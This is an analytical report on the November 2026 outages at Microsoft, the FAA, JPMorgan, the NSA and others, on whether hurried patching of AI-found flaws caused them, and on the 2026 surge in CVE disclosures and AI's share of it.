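"Missing" marks a gap in the table and does not mean that nobody recorded the date or figure.

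These emergencies added three entries to the public list of vulnerabilities, two for PHP and one for Java. Oracle's November update alone contained 652 patches (Cerrudo, 2026, *Oracle's 652 Security Patches Target Java, Critical Flaws*). A simple count gives Java4Shell the same weight as any other flaw in that update. Severity scores don't distinguish the emergencies well either, since Java4Shell scored 8.1 and a flaw in a program with fifty users can score higher.

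If only one in ten of the 42 million PHP services needed a person's attention, for ten minutes each, the work would take 700,000 hours, or about 350 people working for a year. A minor flaw in a product that 500 companies use would take 500 hours to fix at an hour per company, so 1,400 such flaws would take as much time as the PHP pair. The inputs are invented, but ten minutes is a low estimate for PHP, given that operators spent a day just finding out whether they ran it.

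Fixes for minor flaws also tend to arrive together. An office computer installs Microsoft's 1,400 or so October fixes as one package, on a date that staff have known for months. The PHP patch came on a Wednesday afternoon, a day earlier than even the people told about it in advance expected, and staff had to drop other work to install it. If the number of known flaws doubled, a company's workload could therefore stay almost the same as long as the fixes all came in the usual monthly packages, while just two more flaws like PHP's could seriously disrupt its month.

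## The November outages, case by case

Four questions apply to each outage: was the operator changing its systems, was the change a security patch, had AI found the flaw it fixed, and did haste contribute to the outage? Some operators have disclosed much more than others. Microsoft gave its customers a fifteen-page report, while the NSA only briefly mentioned maintenance.

### Microsoft 365, 12 to 13 November

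Microsoft 365 is a package of office software that includes Outlook for email and Teams for chat and meetings. Accounts of its outage differ on the date and length. Grantham-Philips and colleagues date it to 11 November. According to The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026), an automatic system moved Teams traffic onto the servers that also handle Outlook just after 8 p.m. New York time on the 11th. Some servers failed overnight, but Microsoft did not realise it had a serious problem until 11.30 the next morning. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, a summary of Microsoft's final report, puts the start at 16:20 UTC on Thursday the 12th (11.20 a.m. in New York) and the end at 16:10 UTC on Friday.

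Most customers lost service on the 12th and were without it for 23 hours and 50 minutes. The traffic move that helped set off the failure took place on the 11th. Microsoft declared the incident resolved at 04:15 UTC on Saturday, almost 36 hours after the outage began, but it spent the last twelve hours monitoring the service and clearing delayed email.

*Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that 450 million users lost access to their inboxes. According to Microsoft's final report, access varied by region and hour and was sometimes partial, so that figure is probably closer to the number of people who use the service than to the number locked out at any one time. Staff at many companies and government offices went back to phone calls and pen and paper.

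A Windows fix that Microsoft had installed in July caused the outage. The fix was made only for the "gateway" servers that connections to Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, pass through. It ran without trouble for more than three months, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), but it contained a defect that caused lock contention, according to Constantin's *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (2026). When several processor cores need the same piece of data, a lock lets one core use it while the others wait. With many cores and heavy traffic, the queue can grow until the server runs out of processor time and memory and stops responding.

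In its final report, Microsoft (2026) named three conditions that together triggered the defect: planned maintenance had reduced the number of working servers, Teams traffic had moved onto the email gateways, and North American traffic was at its daily peak. In its preliminary report five days earlier, Microsoft had instead attributed the missing servers to an unrelated issue the day before the outage, which put nearly 14 percent of capacity out of action. Both descriptions could be right if the maintenance went wrong. Deutscher's account of "two separate bugs" seems to count the previous day's issue as the second bug, whereas Microsoft's final report describes one defect and three ordinary conditions.

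Once some servers froze, the rest had to take over their work. If 14 of 100 equal servers are missing, each of the remaining 86 carries about 16 percent more than usual, even before the Teams traffic arrives. If half of those 86 then freeze, each remaining server carries more than twice its usual load and is likely to freeze too. In the actual outage, more than 80 percent of the servers stopped responding within two hours. Office Watch reports that the barriers meant to keep a failure in one region from spreading to others did not work.

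Recovery was slow for two reasons. A backlog of email and log-in attempts swamped each server as soon as it restarted. Microsoft's usual remedy, undoing the latest changes, failed because the faulty change was months old, so engineers had to write a new update that restored the old code. They began installing it at 07:20 UTC on Friday, 15 hours after the outage started, and brought servers back in batches, beginning with Asia and the Pacific.

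Microsoft was therefore not installing the faulty change when the service failed. It is unknown whether the July fix was a security patch. Microsoft did not tell the Associated Press what the fix was for, but it released a great many security patches that month. The company said that the outage did not stem from "AI / agents". That rules out an AI agent having broken the servers, but an AI model could still have found the problem that the fix was meant to repair.

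Haste is a poor explanation for Microsoft's failure to catch this defect. Microsoft tests network changes in a lab and on a small part of its network before installing them everywhere. The lab tests concentrated on older, weaker machines because Microsoft expected those to fail first, but the defect was worst on new machines with many cores. Another month of testing on the same lab machines would not have found the defect. Workload could have kept staff from building a more realistic lab, though nobody has said that it did.

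The planned maintenance may have included installing patches, as maintenance often does. But Microsoft wrote that the three conditions together were within normal operating limits and would have caused no disruption without the defect. If some of the missing servers were down for patching, that was at most one of several things that exposed the old defect.

### The FAA ground stop, 13 November

At about 3.30 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 13 November, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a technical problem and ordered a nationwide ground stop, which keeps aircraft from taking off. The agency's question-and-answer page, *Nationwide Ground Stop*, calls the order a precaution. The FAA had first reported communication problems at several air route traffic control centers, the offices that direct planes flying between airports. Deutscher reports that the failure disrupted radio contact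 with aircraft and the supply of radar data. The stop lasted more than four hours and led to more than 12,000 cancelled flights. It was the longest nationwide ground stop in 25 years, according to Grantham-Philips and colleagues.

Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said early findings pointed to the contractor L3Harris, which was updating old technology at a remote location, according to *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade* (Berger and Rose, 2026). By the following Thursday, the inquiry pointed to two sites, according to *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026). One was a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where L3Harris had been installing a new router, a device that directs traffic between parts of a network. The FAA also mentioned unstable "legacy", or old, equipment.

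The old equipment and the new router may both have contributed to the outage. A new router can send messages that old equipment handles badly, much as the corrected library in the bank example rejected files from old scanners. Or the router itself may have been faulty or wrongly set up. To find out, the FAA and L3Harris ran diagnostic tests on routers from Texas and Arkansas, with help from the FBI and the network-equipment makers Juniper and Cisco, according to Kite (2026), in *FAA ground stop*. The FBI may have helped only to rule out an attack, so its involvement doesn't show that investigators suspected one.

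The change to the FAA's network was a device replacement, and no official has described it as a security patch or connected it with an AI-found flaw. New equipment often comes with newer software that includes security fixes, so installing a new router can improve security, but that would be a side benefit of modernisation rather than a hurried response to a newly discovered flaw.

Homeland Security Secretary Mullin's remark about new technology on top of very old systems fits this outage better than the other officials' explanations. It also suggests a different remedy, because slowing down security patches would not have helped the FAA, and postponing the replacement of old equipment would have left the agency with the instability it was trying to remove.

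### JPMorgan Chase and other banks, 16 November

On Monday 16 November, JPMorgan Chase customers had trouble with online banking. The bank said a software bug had affected its internal hardware systems, which delayed transactions for its own customers and for others sending money to related accounts.

Several other banks appeared in that day's news, but they may not have had separate faults. Gioino writes that a bug at Chase kept both Chase and Wells Fargo customers from reaching their money. A Straits Times headline described JPMorgan as fixing a technical issue that delayed online banking at major US banks. Banks send one another payments all day, so a fault at one bank can stall a transfer for a customer of another. Forlini also lists Bank of America among the banks with outages that week. If its trouble also came through Chase, a single failure at Chase explains what looked like three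 or four bank failures.

Senator Warner's spokesperson linked "the banking outages" to the botched installation of patches. The plural suggests a pattern across the industry, which would support the idea that a general rush to patch was causing outages at banks. A single bug at Chase would be weaker evidence for that idea.

The timing of Chase's failure is consistent with a faulty patch, but equally with a fault in a new payments feature or a routine upgrade. Banks prefer to change their systems at weekends, when fewer people use them, and a change made on a Sunday first runs under full load on Monday. Identifying the cause would require knowing what JPMorgan changed in the days before the outage, and neither the bank nor Warner's office has named a patch.

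Mark Giles, research director at Ookla, which owns the outage-tracking site Downdetector, gave Gioino another explanation for bank outages in general. He has seen a cycle over the past three to four years in which a bank introduces something new and spends less on making its systems resilient. Outages creep up, customers complain, the bank invests, and outages fall again. Giles said he was not claiming that this had happened at Chase. Security patches play no part in this cycle, so outages caused by it should follow product launches and budget cuts, whereas outages caused by patching should follow large security updates.

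### United Airlines, 16 November

On the same Monday, several applications that United Airlines pilots use went offline for 30 minutes. Deutscher reports that the airline delayed departures and that the problem affected fewer than 150 flights. United blamed a technical issue but did not say whether a software change was involved.

The FAA's failure led to more than 80 cancellations for every flight that United's affected. But United's outage came three days after the ground stop, so it was easy to see it as part of the same trouble. On a quieter Monday, a half-hour outage at one airline might have received little national attention.

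### The NSA's classified network, 17 November

The case that a bad patch caused an outage is strongest for the NSA. NSANet, the internal network that the agency's staff use to exchange classified information, went offline on Tuesday 17 November. The agency said this happened "during scheduled routine maintenance". Deutscher reported the next day that neither the length nor the cause of the outage had been specified.

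Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, had already said on Fox News that patching after October's PHP alert had led some systems to "not come back up" as expected. "That is what has happened ..." he added. His is the only official comment on the November outages that connects a particular set of patches with a particular failure, and his job gives him direct access to the agency's explanation. Warner's spokesperson also linked the NSA outage to a botched patch, although the spokesperson and Clayton may have relied on the same briefing.

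Clayton's phrase suggests that some machines failed to restart after the patch, perhaps because a setting had not been saved or because one server needed another that was still switched off. In such a case the patch led to the restart but was not faulty.

The NSA's statement is consistent with this, but the words "scheduled" and "routine" count somewhat against haste. The PHP patch came out on 21 October, so if staff installed it during planned maintenance on 17 November, they had nearly four weeks to test it, though they may not have done so. They may instead have installed it quickly in October, with the damage appearing only when the November maintenance brought the first full restart. In that case, haste in October could have contributed to the outage. Clayton's remark is consistent with both possibilities.

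If Clayton was right, the NSA outage followed a security patch for flaws that researchers had found with AI's help. It is not known whether haste contributed. Clayton spoke on the day of the failure, when engineers may still have been working out what had gone wrong.

Clayton also offered an explanation for the week's other outages. According to Deutscher, he said officials had "looked very closely" at them, had ruled out cyberattacks and believed the disruptions came from companies patching "on much larger scale" than before. That explanation is wrong, or at least far too general, for the week as a whole. Microsoft traced its outage to a fix from July, and the FAA's inquiry pointed to a router and old equipment. Clayton is a good source on the NSA's network, but much less reliable on systems that private companies run.

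### Apple and Marriott, 17 November

Apple also had an outage that Tuesday. Grantham-Philips and colleagues list Apple Music, the App Store and AppleCare among the services affected, and Gioino adds Apple Pay and the online storage service iCloud. Apple said that an internal update caused the outage, which suggests a change to its own servers, so customers' phones were probably not at fault.

Apple has answered only one of the four questions. It was changing its systems, but it has not said publicly whether the update was a security patch. Large companies also change their servers to add features, increase capacity and fix ordinary bugs. Apple is a partner in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, so it probably had AI-found flaws to fix in November. This makes a security patch more plausible than it would be at a company with no such programme, but it does not show what this particular update was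 for.

The hotel company Marriott said that a technical issue had caused sign-in problems on its website and app. This was the least informative explanation of the week, because the term "technical issue" could describe almost any computer failure.

### The answers side by side

| Outage | Date and length | Was a change under way? | A security patch? | AI-found flaw? | Did haste matter? | Who says so? |
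|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | 12–13 Nov, 23 h 50 min | Maintenance; the faulty fix dated from July | Purpose of July fix not stated | Unknown | No sign of it | Microsoft's incident reports |
| FAA | 13 Nov, over 4 h | Yes, a router installation | No sign of one | No sign of one | No sign of it | FAA; Duffy |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 Nov, length missing | Not stated by the bank | Yes, according to Warner's office | Implied by Warner's office | Implied by Warner's office | JPMorgan (bug only); Warner's spokesperson |
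| United Airlines | 16 Nov, 30 min | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | United (technical issue only) |
| NSA | 17 Nov, length missing | Yes, maintenance | Yes, for PHP | Yes, with human guidance | Unknown | NSA (maintenance only); Clayton; Warner's spokesperson |
| Apple | 17 Nov, length missing | Yes, an internal update | Not stated | Unknown | Unknown | Apple |
| Marriott | 17 Nov, length missing | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Marriott (technical issue only) |
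| Workday | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |

Workday, which makes payroll and personnel software, also had an outage that week. Its row in the table is filled with "missing", so the outage is not evidence for or against the patching explanation.

The outages with the fullest explanations give the least support to the idea that hurried patching was the cause. Microsoft described its failure in detail, and hurried patching plays no clear part in it. The FAA has named a place, a contractor and a device. The support comes from the bank and NSA cases, where the operators have said little and politicians or officials have supplied the rest. This is partly because a brief explanation rules out less. "Software bug" is compatible with a bad patch in a way that "a lock in a Windows process on many-core servers" is not. But an operator that broke its own system with a rushed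 patch would also have reasons to say little, so silence is weak evidence either way.

Stanciuc noted that most operators blamed system upgrades that had gone wrong, but that description covers changes as different as an old Windows fix, a router and an update to Apple's servers. Only the NSA's change has a public link to a known vulnerability. Reading "upgrade" as "security patch" would therefore suggest four cases of bad patching, when there is good evidence of only one.

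Applied to the whole week, The Washington Sun's account is therefore probably wrong about the two outages that disrupted the most people.

### Whether the week was unusual

A large enough cluster of failures would suggest a common cause, even if no one could name it. No US agency publishes a running count of outages, so the closest measure is Downdetector, where people report apps and websites that aren't working. Gioino obtained Downdetector's figures for the seven days ending Tuesday 17 November. The site received 6.4 million reports from the United States, four times as many as in a typical week, and 14 million worldwide, three times the usual number.

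Microsoft's outage produced most of the week's US reports, nearly 3.9 million, and was the largest on Downdetector since Amazon's cloud service failed in October 2025. Going by Gioino's figures, a typical week brings about 1.6 million US reports. Without Microsoft, the week would have had about 2.5 million, roughly one and a half times the norm. The "four times the norm" figure therefore mostly reflects how many people use Outlook at work. Chase and Apple, with about 90,000 and 81,000 reports, together made up less than 3 percent of the US total.

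Counting outages gives each failure equal weight. Downdetector calls an outage large if one company draws more than 50,000 US reports in a day. Large outages happen slightly more than once a week on average, and this week had four. Only Christmas week and one week in June had more in the past year. The count for the past 30 days was typical because October was quiet.

If large outages occur independently at an average rate of λ = 1.1 a week, the number in a week follows the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of unrelated events. The probability of exactly k outages is e^(−λ) λ^k / k!. The probabilities for zero to three add up to about 0.974, so the chance of four or more is about 2.6 percent, or a little more than one such week a year. The chance is somewhat higher for a seven-day period chosen because it contained many outages, since it could have begun on any day. A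 cluster like November's is therefore uncommon, but coincidence can easily produce one.

Giles agreed. "I think this looks like a bit of a coincidence," he told Gioino, and he saw nothing linking the outages.

The calculation assumes that outages are independent, but the past year suggests that they are not entirely. By the same formula, a week with five or more large outages should occur about once every three and a half years, yet there were two such weeks in the past year. Large outages may cluster because of heavy traffic, particularly at Christmas, or because many companies depend on the same cloud providers. Hurried patching could also cause clusters, but the clustering alone does not make that explanation more likely than the others.

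The timing of the outages supports the patching explanation slightly more. November's Patch Tuesday fell on the 10th, and every dated outage in the table came within the next seven days, as that explanation would predict. But nearly a quarter of all days fall within a week after a Patch Tuesday, so a cluster at a random time would have a fair chance of landing there, and the causes given for the Microsoft and FAA outages have no known connection with that month's patches. Christmas week, which had more large outages, began almost two weeks after December's Patch Tuesday. Downdetector's records could provide better evidence than this one week. If large outages have clustered after Patch Tuesdays since April but did not in earlier years, patching would be a serious candidate for the cause.

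The longer trend counts against a large effect. Outages in Downdetector's US and UK data have fallen since about 2022, excluding the pandemic years. October is even harder to explain if more patches simply mean more outages. Large outages were rarer than usual that month, although operators had Microsoft's record monthly update to install and were rushing to patch PHP. Damage from patching may take weeks to appear, as it may have done at the NSA, or bad patches may mostly cause small failures, such as a council website going down, that draw fewer than 50,000 complaints.

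Complaints are good evidence that many people noticed a failure and of roughly when it began, but weaker evidence of how many systems failed. On 17 November Downdetector flagged problems at 67 US services, the most on any day of the year, compared with 16 on a typical day. Some of those services may have been working, because a customer whose payment fails can blame the shop, the bank or the phone company, and people who have just read about outages are quicker to suspect one. Complaints also don't measure harm. Chase drew about 165 times its normal number of reports, but a report from someone who cannot pay rent for a day counts the same as one from someone who cannot buy a song.

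Complaints don't show the cause of an outage either. An Apple customer sees the same error message whether the problem came from a security patch, a new feature or a faulty cable. Downdetector also depends on reports from the public. It could record complaints from millions of Outlook users, but none from the classified NSA network, which has no public users. That network is the only system that an official has publicly tied to a specific set of patches.

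## How many flaws are being disclosed

By 5 December 2026, the CVE list, an international list of known vulnerabilities, had gained 109,348 entries for the year, more than in 2024 and 2025 together. That total is the sum of the monthly figures in *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a dataset from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI counts each entry in the month it was published, which may be long after the flaw was found. The last column of the table covers flaws that score at least 7 out of 10 for severity.

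| Month | CVEs in 2025 | CVEs in 2026 | 2026 ÷ 2025 | High or critical in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4,249 | 4,275 | 1.0 | 2,035 |
| February | 3,671 | 4,417 | 1.2 | 1,905 |
| March | 3,993 | 5,923 | 1.5 | 2,926 |
| April | 4,028 | 5,649 | 1.4 | 2,561 |
| May | 3,977 | 6,824 | 1.7 | 3,247 |
| June | 3,672 | 7,815 | 2.1 | 4,125 |
| July | 3,725 | 9,756 | 2.6 | 5,421 |
| August | 3,498 | 12,252 | 3.5 | 7,045 |
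| September | 4,312 | 14,922 | 3.5 | 7,748 |
| October | 4,235 | 17,001 | 4.0 | 8,492 |
| November | 3,009 | 17,223 | 5.7 | 7,995 |

January 2026 had no more new entries than January 2025. The monthly number then tripled between April and October, a rate of doubling about every four months. Growth slowed after that, with 548 new entries a day in October and 574 in November. Comparing November 2026 with November 2025 exaggerates the increase because November 2025 had unusually few entries. December 2025 had unusually many, and November 2026 had about four times the average of those two months.

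### Why the totals differ

VulnCheck, a firm that sells information about vulnerabilities, had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by the afternoon of 13 November. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that the tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Epoch AI's count had reached 100,928 in its version of 21 November.

Anyone who counts CVEs has to make a few choices. A number reserved in December 2025 but published in January 2026 begins with "CVE-2025", so it can be counted under 2025 by its number or 2026 by its publication date. Issuing organisations sometimes withdraw numbers, and a count can include or exclude them. Some people count from the CVE Program's files, and others from the copy in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD).

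The last two choices may explain much of the gap. DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (2026) used the NVD and counted 88,770 by 25 October, while Epoch AI's count did not reach that level until the end of the month. The NVD keeps withdrawn entries, so a count based on it can be a few thousand higher. VulnCheck may also have switched methods. Its total was 93,450 on 9 November, and reaching 100,222 four days later would have taken about 1,700 new entries a day, three times the month's average.

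Totals for 2025 range from Epoch AI's 47,801 to the 49,972 that Computer Weekly (2026) attributes to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a non-profit association. This spread of less than 5 percent is small compared with the growth of the list, which more than doubled.

A bigger problem is that organisations differ on which bugs get a CVE number. The Linux kernel team assigns CVEs to many ordinary bug fixes because, according to its policy as quoted in Jericho (2026), "any bug could be a security bug". The kernel developer gregkh counted 2,308 Linux CVEs in the first half of 2026, compared with 1,752 for Google and 843 for Microsoft, and complained that other makers submit only the flaws they feel like submitting. If Microsoft adopted the Linux policy, its count would jump even if nobody found a new flaw.

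### Serious flaws at the large software makers

To reduce this noise, Epoch AI (2026) separately tracks 21 organisations that make widely used software or hardware, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Oracle and Linux. They published about 1,550 high- and critical-severity CVEs in June and about 2,500 in July. Before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, their monthly record was about 490, roughly a fifth of July's total.

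An earlier version of the analysis put June at more than 3.5 times the old record, but the newer figures put it at a little over three times. The numbers changed because organisations keep scoring and correcting entries after publication, which raised the old record from about 440. A separate tally by Poleg (2026), in *Data Dashboard*, covers twenty of the same organisations and shows a similar rise, with serious flaws increasing from 433 in July 2025 to 2,363 a year later and critical ones from 63 to 703.

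The number of flaws that count as serious depends heavily on the rating scale. Google's threat intelligence group counted 10,740 disclosures in August and rated 350 of them, or 3 percent, as high-risk, according to Woollacott's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026). In Epoch AI's data, which mostly use the score given by whoever issued the CVE, 57 percent of August's entries were rated high or critical. From January to August, Google's measure rose by 167 percent and Epoch AI's by about 250 percent.

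The sources disagree more about the share of flaws that are critical. Trend Micro (2026) writes that it has roughly halved as the total has grown, but in Epoch AI's figures it rose from 8 percent in 2025 to nearly 11 percent in 2026. The number of serious flaws has clearly risen, but it is uncertain whether the average flaw has become more or less serious.

Microsoft's Patch Tuesday releases show the same climb at a single company. The May release fixed nearly 140 flaws, according to the training institute SANS. June's fixed 204 (Ullrich 2026, *Microsoft June 2026 Patch Tuesday*), a record until July's 622. October's fixed about 1,400, more than gregkh's tally gives Microsoft for the first half of 2026. Sources differ in how they count fixes for Microsoft's browser and cloud services, so small differences between months mean little, but this can't explain the rise from 170 in October 2025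 to about 1,400 a year later.

### Why the forecasts failed

In February, FIRST forecast a median of 59,427 CVEs for 2026, with a 90 percent chance of a total between 30,012 and 117,673, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026). In June, FIRST raised its forecast to about 66,000. The year's CVE count passed that number in mid-September.

The June figure closely matches one in Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, which projected 65,632 from daily counts up to 30 April. Gamblin used exponential smoothing, which in its simplest form keeps a running level L and updates it each day with the new count y:

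L(today) = α × y(today) + (1 − α) × L(yesterday)

Here α is between 0 and 1, and a higher α gives recent days more weight. The forecast for every future day is the latest level. Fuller versions add a trend and a weekly pattern, but they still project past patterns forward. With data ending in April, the method gave a forecast of 5,593 CVEs for November, about a third of the actual number.

Gamblin warned that the model assumed the existing pattern of publication would continue. He mostly worried that the total would be lower than forecast once a burst of cataloguing ended. He also expected AI searches for flaws to become important in the second half of the year, but the model did not account for them because almost none of their results were in the data yet.

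In February, FIRST published a median forecast of 59,427 CVEs for the year. Spread evenly, that would give about 19,500 by the end of April, and the actual number was 20,293. By that measure, the forecast was still nearly right in April and went wrong only afterwards. The update's best-known finding, which Salivio (2026) repeated in *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*, was that publications were running 46 percent above the February forecast, but Gamblin's comparison uses a February forecast of 43,757 for the year instead of the published median.

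FIRST's wide February range has held up better than its June revision, but the year's total may still exceed it. At November's daily pace, the total would pass the top of the range, 117,673, around 20 December and finish near 124,000. The holidays may slow publication enough to prevent that, since people have to publish the entries. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) notes that a dip in the count often means staff are away.

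### How much of the rise is due to AI

Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told The Register that AI-assisted searching was driving "a majority of what we're seeing". But four days earlier, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) had traced only 442 of the year's CVEs, about 0.5 percent, to Anthropic. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity found them by searching CVE records, GitHub's security advisories, Linux kernel change notes and Anthropic's ledger, and by reading vendors' notices by hand.

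The two figures are compatible because Anthropic is one of many firms and people searching with AI. VulnCheck attributed 1,061 flaws in the first half of the year to AI-assisted discovery of any kind, according to The Next Web (2026). That is about 3 percent of Epoch AI's count for those months. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) reported that only 126 published CVEs had come from Project Glasswing by July. That is roughly one for every eight flaws credited to AI. If that ratio held until November, the 442 would imply about 3,700 flaws credited to AI overall, still only 4 percent of the year's CVEs.

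Credits probably miss most of AI's contribution. A CVE record can name the finder but doesn't have to say what tools they used. A company that finds flaws in its own products has no outsider to credit. According to SANS, Microsoft wrote that "many" of May's flaws were found through its AI work, but gave no number. Many of Anthropic's findings are also still unpublished.

One CVE number can also cover several flaws. Gamblin counted only 176 Mozilla CVEs in total from January to April, so at least 95 of the 271 flaws Mozilla fixed in one version of Firefox did not have their own number by then.

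Credits can also overstate AI's contribution. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that the projects had fixed 18 of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic deserves credit for finding these flaws, but they would have become known without its work.

Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) has better data, because the company asks everyone who reports a WordPress flaw to its reward programme whether they used AI. The share who said they had used "some form of AI" rose from 16 percent in late November 2025 to about 66 percent by the spring. That phrase could cover anything from a model that explained a few lines of code to one that found the flaw unaided. Heavy use of AI doesn't always raise the number of CVEs. Patchstack, which issues many of the CVEs for WordPress add-ons,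 published 43 percent fewer from January to April than a year earlier, by Gamblin's count.

#### The other causes

Changes in cataloguing explain the rise in the first four months of 2026 better than AI does. GitHub, which hosts the code of most open-source projects, published 4,313 CVEs in that period, up from 785. Gamblin attributes this to a larger staff and a campaign to give CVE numbers to old advisories that had none. VulnCheck, which issues numbers for flaws that no other organisation has claimed, went from 26 to 837. Together the two added 4,339 CVEs, about the same as the growth of the whole list. Increases elsewhere roughly cancelled out decreases at Patchstack and at MITRE, the non-profit that helps run the CVE list.

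VulnCheck, by contrast, treated similar figures as signs that AI was changing disclosure. *The First CVE Wave* (Garrity, 2026) listed rises of 476 percent at GitHub, 563 percent for Chrome and 170 percent for Apache. The Chrome and Apache figures are stronger evidence than GitHub's because those two assign CVE numbers to flaws in their own software and had no comparable campaign to catalogue old ones.

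Cataloguing explains much less of the increase after April. Gamblin projected that GitHub and VulnCheck together would publish about 10,800 CVEs from May to December, or 1,350 a month. Even three times that rate would be less than a quarter of November's total. Epoch AI's figures for 21 large organisations also support this. The number of serious flaws published in a month rose by about 3,750 between July 2025 and July 2026. These organisations account for at least 2,000 of that rise, since they had never published more than about 490 in a month before Mythos.

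More organisations can now issue CVEs. The CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026) reported more than 500 such organisations in May, with 23 newly added. Some of the CVEs they issue are for flaws that would otherwise have gone unlisted. Others replace CVEs that MITRE would have issued, and MITRE's output fell by 29 percent in early 2026, so new issuers are unlikely to have contributed much to a fourfold rise.

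The amount of software also grows every year, and new products bring new flaws. OpenClaw, an AI agent program first released in late 2025, had 495 CVEs in the first half of 2026, more than Oracle but only 1.4 percent of the total. The overall amount of software did not triple between April and October.

AI-written code is harder to assess. DefectDojo cites a survey of 831 engineers in which 97 percent used AI coding assistants, and argues that writing code faster means more bugs to find. The only available count comes from a weak source, FoxxeLabs' *AI-Generated Code Vulnerabilities Surge 133% as First AI-Discovered CVE Emerges* (2026), which reports 15 CVEs from AI-written code in February and 133 percent more in March, or about 35. That would be 0.6 percent of March's entries. The true number must be higher, because programmers rarely label code as AI-written. But many such flaws are in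 private or throwaway programs and never get CVEs, and several of the year's best-known finds, including the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, were in code much older than any AI assistant.

Disclosures are also rising because software is getting more attention. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) notes that many open-source projects are getting sustained scrutiny for the first time. Epoch AI likewise suspects that part of the spike comes from more people wanting to find bugs. If news about Mythos led a researcher to find a flaw in an old library with ordinary tools, AI would have contributed to the rise without finding the flaw itself.

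Bressers is therefore probably right about the months since May, when strong models became widely available and serious flaws multiplied at the companies using them. But this argument depends on ruling out the other known causes, and nobody has measured AI's share directly. His explanation looks wrong for January to April.

#### What would settle the share

The CVE Program could add a required field to each record showing whether a model found the flaw, a person found it with a model's help, or no AI was used. A second field for the date of the first report would separate new discoveries from old advisories that had only just received a CVE number. There is plenty of interest in the subject, as more than 700 people registered for the programme's July forum on AI, according to the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes July2026* (2026).

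Records of when each faulty line was written would show how many of the flaws are in new code. If most of the flaws published in November are in code from before 2023, AI-written code cannot be the main cause.

Even perfect labels would not show which flaws people would have found anyway. Estimating that would require comparing similar projects with and without AI searching. For example, a sponsor that planned to scan 200 open-source libraries but could manage only 100 in the first six months could choose those 100 at random. The difference in CVEs between the two groups would then measure what the scanning added. Existing comparisons are weaker because the companies that got the models first were already large, well funded and likely to look for more flaws.

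### What users lost when the US database stopped analysing every flaw

A new CVE record can be very short. Until April, NVD analysts aimed to add details to every record, including a severity score and a machine-readable list of affected products. On 15 April, NIST (2026), which runs the database, announced that it would do this only for flaws that met certain priorities, such as those in critical software. The database still lists the others, but NIST does not schedule them for analysis.

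CVE submissions rose by 263 percent between 2020 and 2025. NIST's staff analysed nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45 percent more than in any earlier year, and still fell further behind. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," Harold Booth of NIST told a conference, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

AI-found flaws were not the main reason for the change, since the backlog dated from early 2024 and the announcement came eight days after Anthropic's. But these flaws have made the change much harder to reverse. At November's pace, organisations publish 42,000 CVEs in about ten weeks.

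NIST also set aside its entire backlog of unanalysed entries from before 1 March 2026. The backlog never included flaws in CISA's known-exploited list, because NIST had always analysed those first. Users can request an analysis by email, and NIST says it will schedule one as resources allow, but they have to know that a flaw matters before they can ask.

The product list is probably the greater loss. The bank in the earlier example might use a scanner that compares its installed programs with the NVD's lists of affected products. If the NVD has no such list for a flaw in the document system, the scanner may report nothing, just as it would if the system were safe. The bank can buy the missing data from a commercial supplier or have staff read each software maker's notices, but a small town council may be able to do neither.

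Some organisations fill in the details themselves when they issue a CVE. In May, the CVE Program's recognition list included 261 of them, about half of all issuers.

Users also lost a second opinion on severity, because NIST now routinely accepts the issuer's score if there is one, instead of scoring every flaw itself. The issuer is often the software's maker, which may prefer to play down its own flaws, while finders have reasons to make their discoveries sound serious. Garrity compared ratings for the same flaws in Anthropic's ledger and found that Claude had rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. An independent score would help a bank decide which rating to believe. It would also help anyone who counts serious flaws, since Epoch AI's figures rely mainly on issuers' scores.

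## What happens to flaws reported to open-source projects

CVE totals leave out flaws that nobody has yet confirmed, reported or published. By November 2026, AI models had flagged tens of thousands of such suspected flaws, and Anthropic has published the fullest account of them. Its dashboard gives a total for each stage from discovery to patch, and its ledger lists each finding that the company has reported or plans to report. The dashboard counts 629 findings as patched, while the ledger marks 217 as fixed, the figure critics have mostly quoted.

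### From candidate to patch

The Anthropic dashboard gave these totals on 2 November, covering 680 open-source projects:

| Stage | Findings | What the total includes |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw, before any check |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Findings that one of six outside security firms has examined |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | Findings that the firms judged to be real |
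| Reported | 5,087 | 1,862 through the firms and 3,225 directly from Anthropic |
| Answered | 3,635 | Reports to which the maintainer has responded |
| Patched | 629 | Flaws for which the maintainer has released a fix since the report |

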